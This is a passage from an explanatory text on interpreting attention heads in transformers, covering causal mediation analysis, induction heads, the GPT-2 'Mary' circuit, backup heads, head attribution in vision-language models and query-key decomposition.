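Causal mediation analysis splits this effect into a part that passes through a chosen component (the mediator) and a part that doesn't. If the ratio is 0.40 with "she" and 0.50 with "he", the total effect is 0.50 / 0.40 − 1 = 0.25.

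- For the **indirect effect**, the text keeps "she", but the head gets the attention weights it would have with "he". If the ratio rises to 0.44, the indirect effect is 0.10.
- For the **direct effect**, the text changes to "he", but the head keeps its weights from the "she" sentence. If the ratio rises to 0.46, the direct effect is 0.15.

Vig and colleagues found that the two parts roughly added up to the total, which isn't guaranteed in a network like this one. The average total effect was 0.25 for GPT-2 small, 0.07 for the same model with random weights, and 1.05 for the largest GPT-2. In every version except the smallest, more of the effect passed through the attention weights of all heads together than around them.

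A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Changing ten well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144. Many heads reduce the effect, so the total for all 144 is smaller than it would be if they all worked in the same direction, and the result doesn't show that the other 134 do nothing.

Head 5-10 was one of the three heads with the largest indirect effects. Vig had linked it to pronouns in 2019 just by looking at its attention, so in this case the causal test supports the visual impression. The other two heads would have been harder to pick out by eye. In the example shown, head 5-8 attends to the words after "nurse" and not to "nurse" itself, while head 4-6 attends to "farmer".

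Vig and colleagues calculated their main figures after dropping the examples in which the swap lowered the ratio and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small. Without this filter, the total effect was 0.115, less than half as large, but the leading heads were largely the same in different versions of the data. The results for BERT were less clear. Whether a few heads dominated in its large version depended on how the researchers calculated the probability of a multi-word ending.

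### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Dursley" appears in a text as the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

This takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head adds information about "Durs" to the position of "ley". The induction head's query at the new "Durs" then matches the key at the earlier "ley", because that position now contains information about the token before it.

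These heads can be recognised by a diagonal stripe in their attention maps when the input is 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Token 51 repeats token 1 and attends to token 2, 49 places back. Token 52 attends to token 3, also 49 places back, and so on. The tokens are random so that grammar or meaning cannot produce the stripe.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also require that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to, which the stripe alone doesn't show.

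"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" investigates whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. It measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. After 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose quickly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. Models with one layer can't combine heads from different layers, as induction heads require, and they developed neither induction heads nor the rapid rise in in-context learning.

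The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current and the previous position's keys:

new keyⱼ = g × keyⱼ + (1 − g) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns the share g, which lies between 0 and 1. The mixture replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

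The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads removed nearly all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues consider the result for small models with feed-forward blocks only suggestive, and they had no ablations for their largest models. For those models, they also mention the alternative explanation that other mechanisms combining several layers may form in the same period.

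Experiments on very small models trained on artificial tasks support the link to training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss drops suddenly when induction heads form in the second layer. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so those heads don't produce the answers directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When only these three could change during training, the head still formed, slightly faster than when all 19 could.

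In larger models, the result depends on what one measures. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Some heads score highly as both types, so when it ablates one type, it keeps any heads that rank in the top 2% for the other. It concludes that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples.

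*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same in three models with different designs. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in loss over the course of a text, the kind of measure Olsson and colleagues used. Induction heads can therefore be important for predicting later tokens without being the main reason a model can learn a task from examples.

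A clear induction pattern also doesn't guarantee that a model depends on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short, repeated random sequences. They removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, or the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the percentage change in the score on 19 few-shot tasks.

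| Model size | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | Repeated sequences added, induction heads removed | Repeated sequences added, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

In the two smaller sizes, training on repeated sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but removing these heads hurt the models less than it hurt those trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training creates spare copies of the heads, so no single one is essential. The smallest model is weak evidence for this, because removing random heads improved its score by 17%, which suggests the score is noisy. At a billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had stronger early induction heads and also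 depended on them more, so the attention patterns and the ablation results agree.

### A circuit for "Mary"

To explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small produces "Mary", Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as those to the final logits or to the queries of certain later heads. This separates what a head does directly from what it does through other heads.

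Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found three "name mover" heads that strongly favour the right name. At the end of the sentence, these heads give "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices and converted the results into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

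Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attend to the names in the same way as the name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When they patched these negative name movers, the logit difference rose. Both types would have a thick line to "Mary" in an attention map, so the map can't be used to tell them apart. They differ in their value and output matrices. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

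Four heads in the two layers before the name movers cause them to attend to "Mary" and not "John". These four heads attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched only the path from these heads to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads in turn receive information about the repeated name from other heads, including induction heads, which here signal where "John" first occurred rather than continuing a repeated sequence.

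The whole circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the original logit difference when all other heads were replaced by their averages. A smaller circuit came even closer to the full model's performance, although it leaves out the negative name movers and some other heads that the full model uses. Closely matching the model's performance therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

Knowing the circuit also helped to predict errors. Since the model detects which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause.

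The account covers one model and sentences from 15 templates. In GPT-2 medium, a few heads also affect the output directly, but not all of them attend to the two names. Even in GPT-2 small, the confusing sentences make some heads attend to the second "Mary", a behaviour the original analysis doesn't cover. The account doesn't explain the feed-forward blocks either, though the model can't do the task when all of those after the first layer are removed.

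### When other heads take over

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail without them. The drop was small because other heads had begun to copy the right name. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads, four of which closely resemble name movers. They suggest that the model may still work with heads missing because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

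A small effect after an ablation can mean that the head does nothing or that another head takes over its role. Someone who saw only the ablation result would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they normally do most of the copying. Path patching found them because it measured their direct effect while holding the other heads fixed.

Backup heads also make it difficult to know when an explanation is complete. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. This was roughly true for random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

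Pruning studies provide further evidence of redundancy. In 2019, teams led by Elena Voita and Paul Michel found that they could remove many heads from trained Transformers with little loss of performance. Sabry and Belz cite both teams for the finding that models contain many redundant heads and a small number of specialised or important ones. A head with a striking attention map may therefore not be essential. But a head that can be pruned with little effect may still contribute to the intact model's output, because a backup head can compensate when it is removed. Average performance on a large test set may also barely change if the removed head matters only for a rare kind of sentence.

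One can remove heads in groups to deal with compensation. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They first blocked one head at a time from attending to the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

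Their alternative, head attribution, blocks many different combinations of heads and fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from which heads are intact. Suppose the logit, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 if at least one of two heads works and 0 if neither does. Removing one head changes nothing, so single ablation gives both heads 0. Fitting the formula to all four combinations gives

predicted logit = 0.25 + 0.5 × (head 1 intact) + 0.5 × (head 2 intact)

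Both heads now get a score of 0.5. The formula is an approximation, since it predicts 0.25 when neither head works and 1.25 when both do. It fitted the real models well, with correlations above 0.88 between predicted and actual logits.

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's score and how much attention it gives to the image. In the LLaVA models, for example, heads in the early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little. Switching heads on in order of their attribution scores restored 80% of the effect with fewer heads than ordering them by attention weight or by the results of ablating each head on its own.

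Attention was a better guide to which parts of the image mattered than to which heads did. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking image tokens instead of heads gave a correlation of 0.70 between a token's score and its attention. Many tokens with high attention still contributed nothing, and attention sinks are one likely reason. So a heatmap over the image may be roughly right even though the same weights are useless for ranking heads.

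The important heads were largely the same for nine other wordings of the question. However, all the wordings asked for a single word naming the main object, and the main test used 200 photographs that the model had identified correctly. Counting objects or comparing their positions may involve other heads.

### Why does a head attend where it does?

Ablation and patching show the effects of a head's attention, while other methods help explain what produces it. BertViz's neuron view splits an attention score into contributions from individual entries of the query and key vectors, but a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. In 2025, Kamath and others instead split the scores into contributions from sparse autoencoder features.

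In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes, such as jam in box Z, and then ask which box contains the jam. At the end of the question, some heads attend to "Z". They may do this because jam was the second object and Z the second box, or because the activations at "Z" contain information about jam.

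To isolate the effect of order, Lee and colleagues multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key for the box in the matching place, then average the resulting grids over many prompts. They do the same for boxes in other places and subtract, which should cancel out whatever doesn't depend on order. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions in the query and key vectors that account for the remaining difference. Order usually takes up two or three directions, and the object's identity takes up nine or ten.

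The score then splits into parts. Suppose the parts of a query that represent order, object and everything else are 2, 1 and 1, and the matching parts of the key for "Z" are 1, 2 and 0.5. The score before scaling is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. Order and object contribute 2 each, and the remaining 0.5 is unexplained. An attention map shows only the weight computed from the total, so it cannot show whether two tokens got the same weight for different reasons.

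To test the directions, Lee and colleagues swapped these parts between the keys of the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either the order part or the object part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. In a similar test with heads that pick out all the fruits or animals in a list, swapping the category part moved much but not all of the attention, so these heads also respond to something else.

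The method finds only features that a researcher has thought of in advance, because someone has to decide which pairs of tokens count as a match. If two features share a direction, the method attributes the contribution of both to the one removed first. Lee and colleagues measured where the attention went, but not which box the model named. To test whether the moved attention changes the answer, one would have to patch the altered weights into the model and measure the logits.
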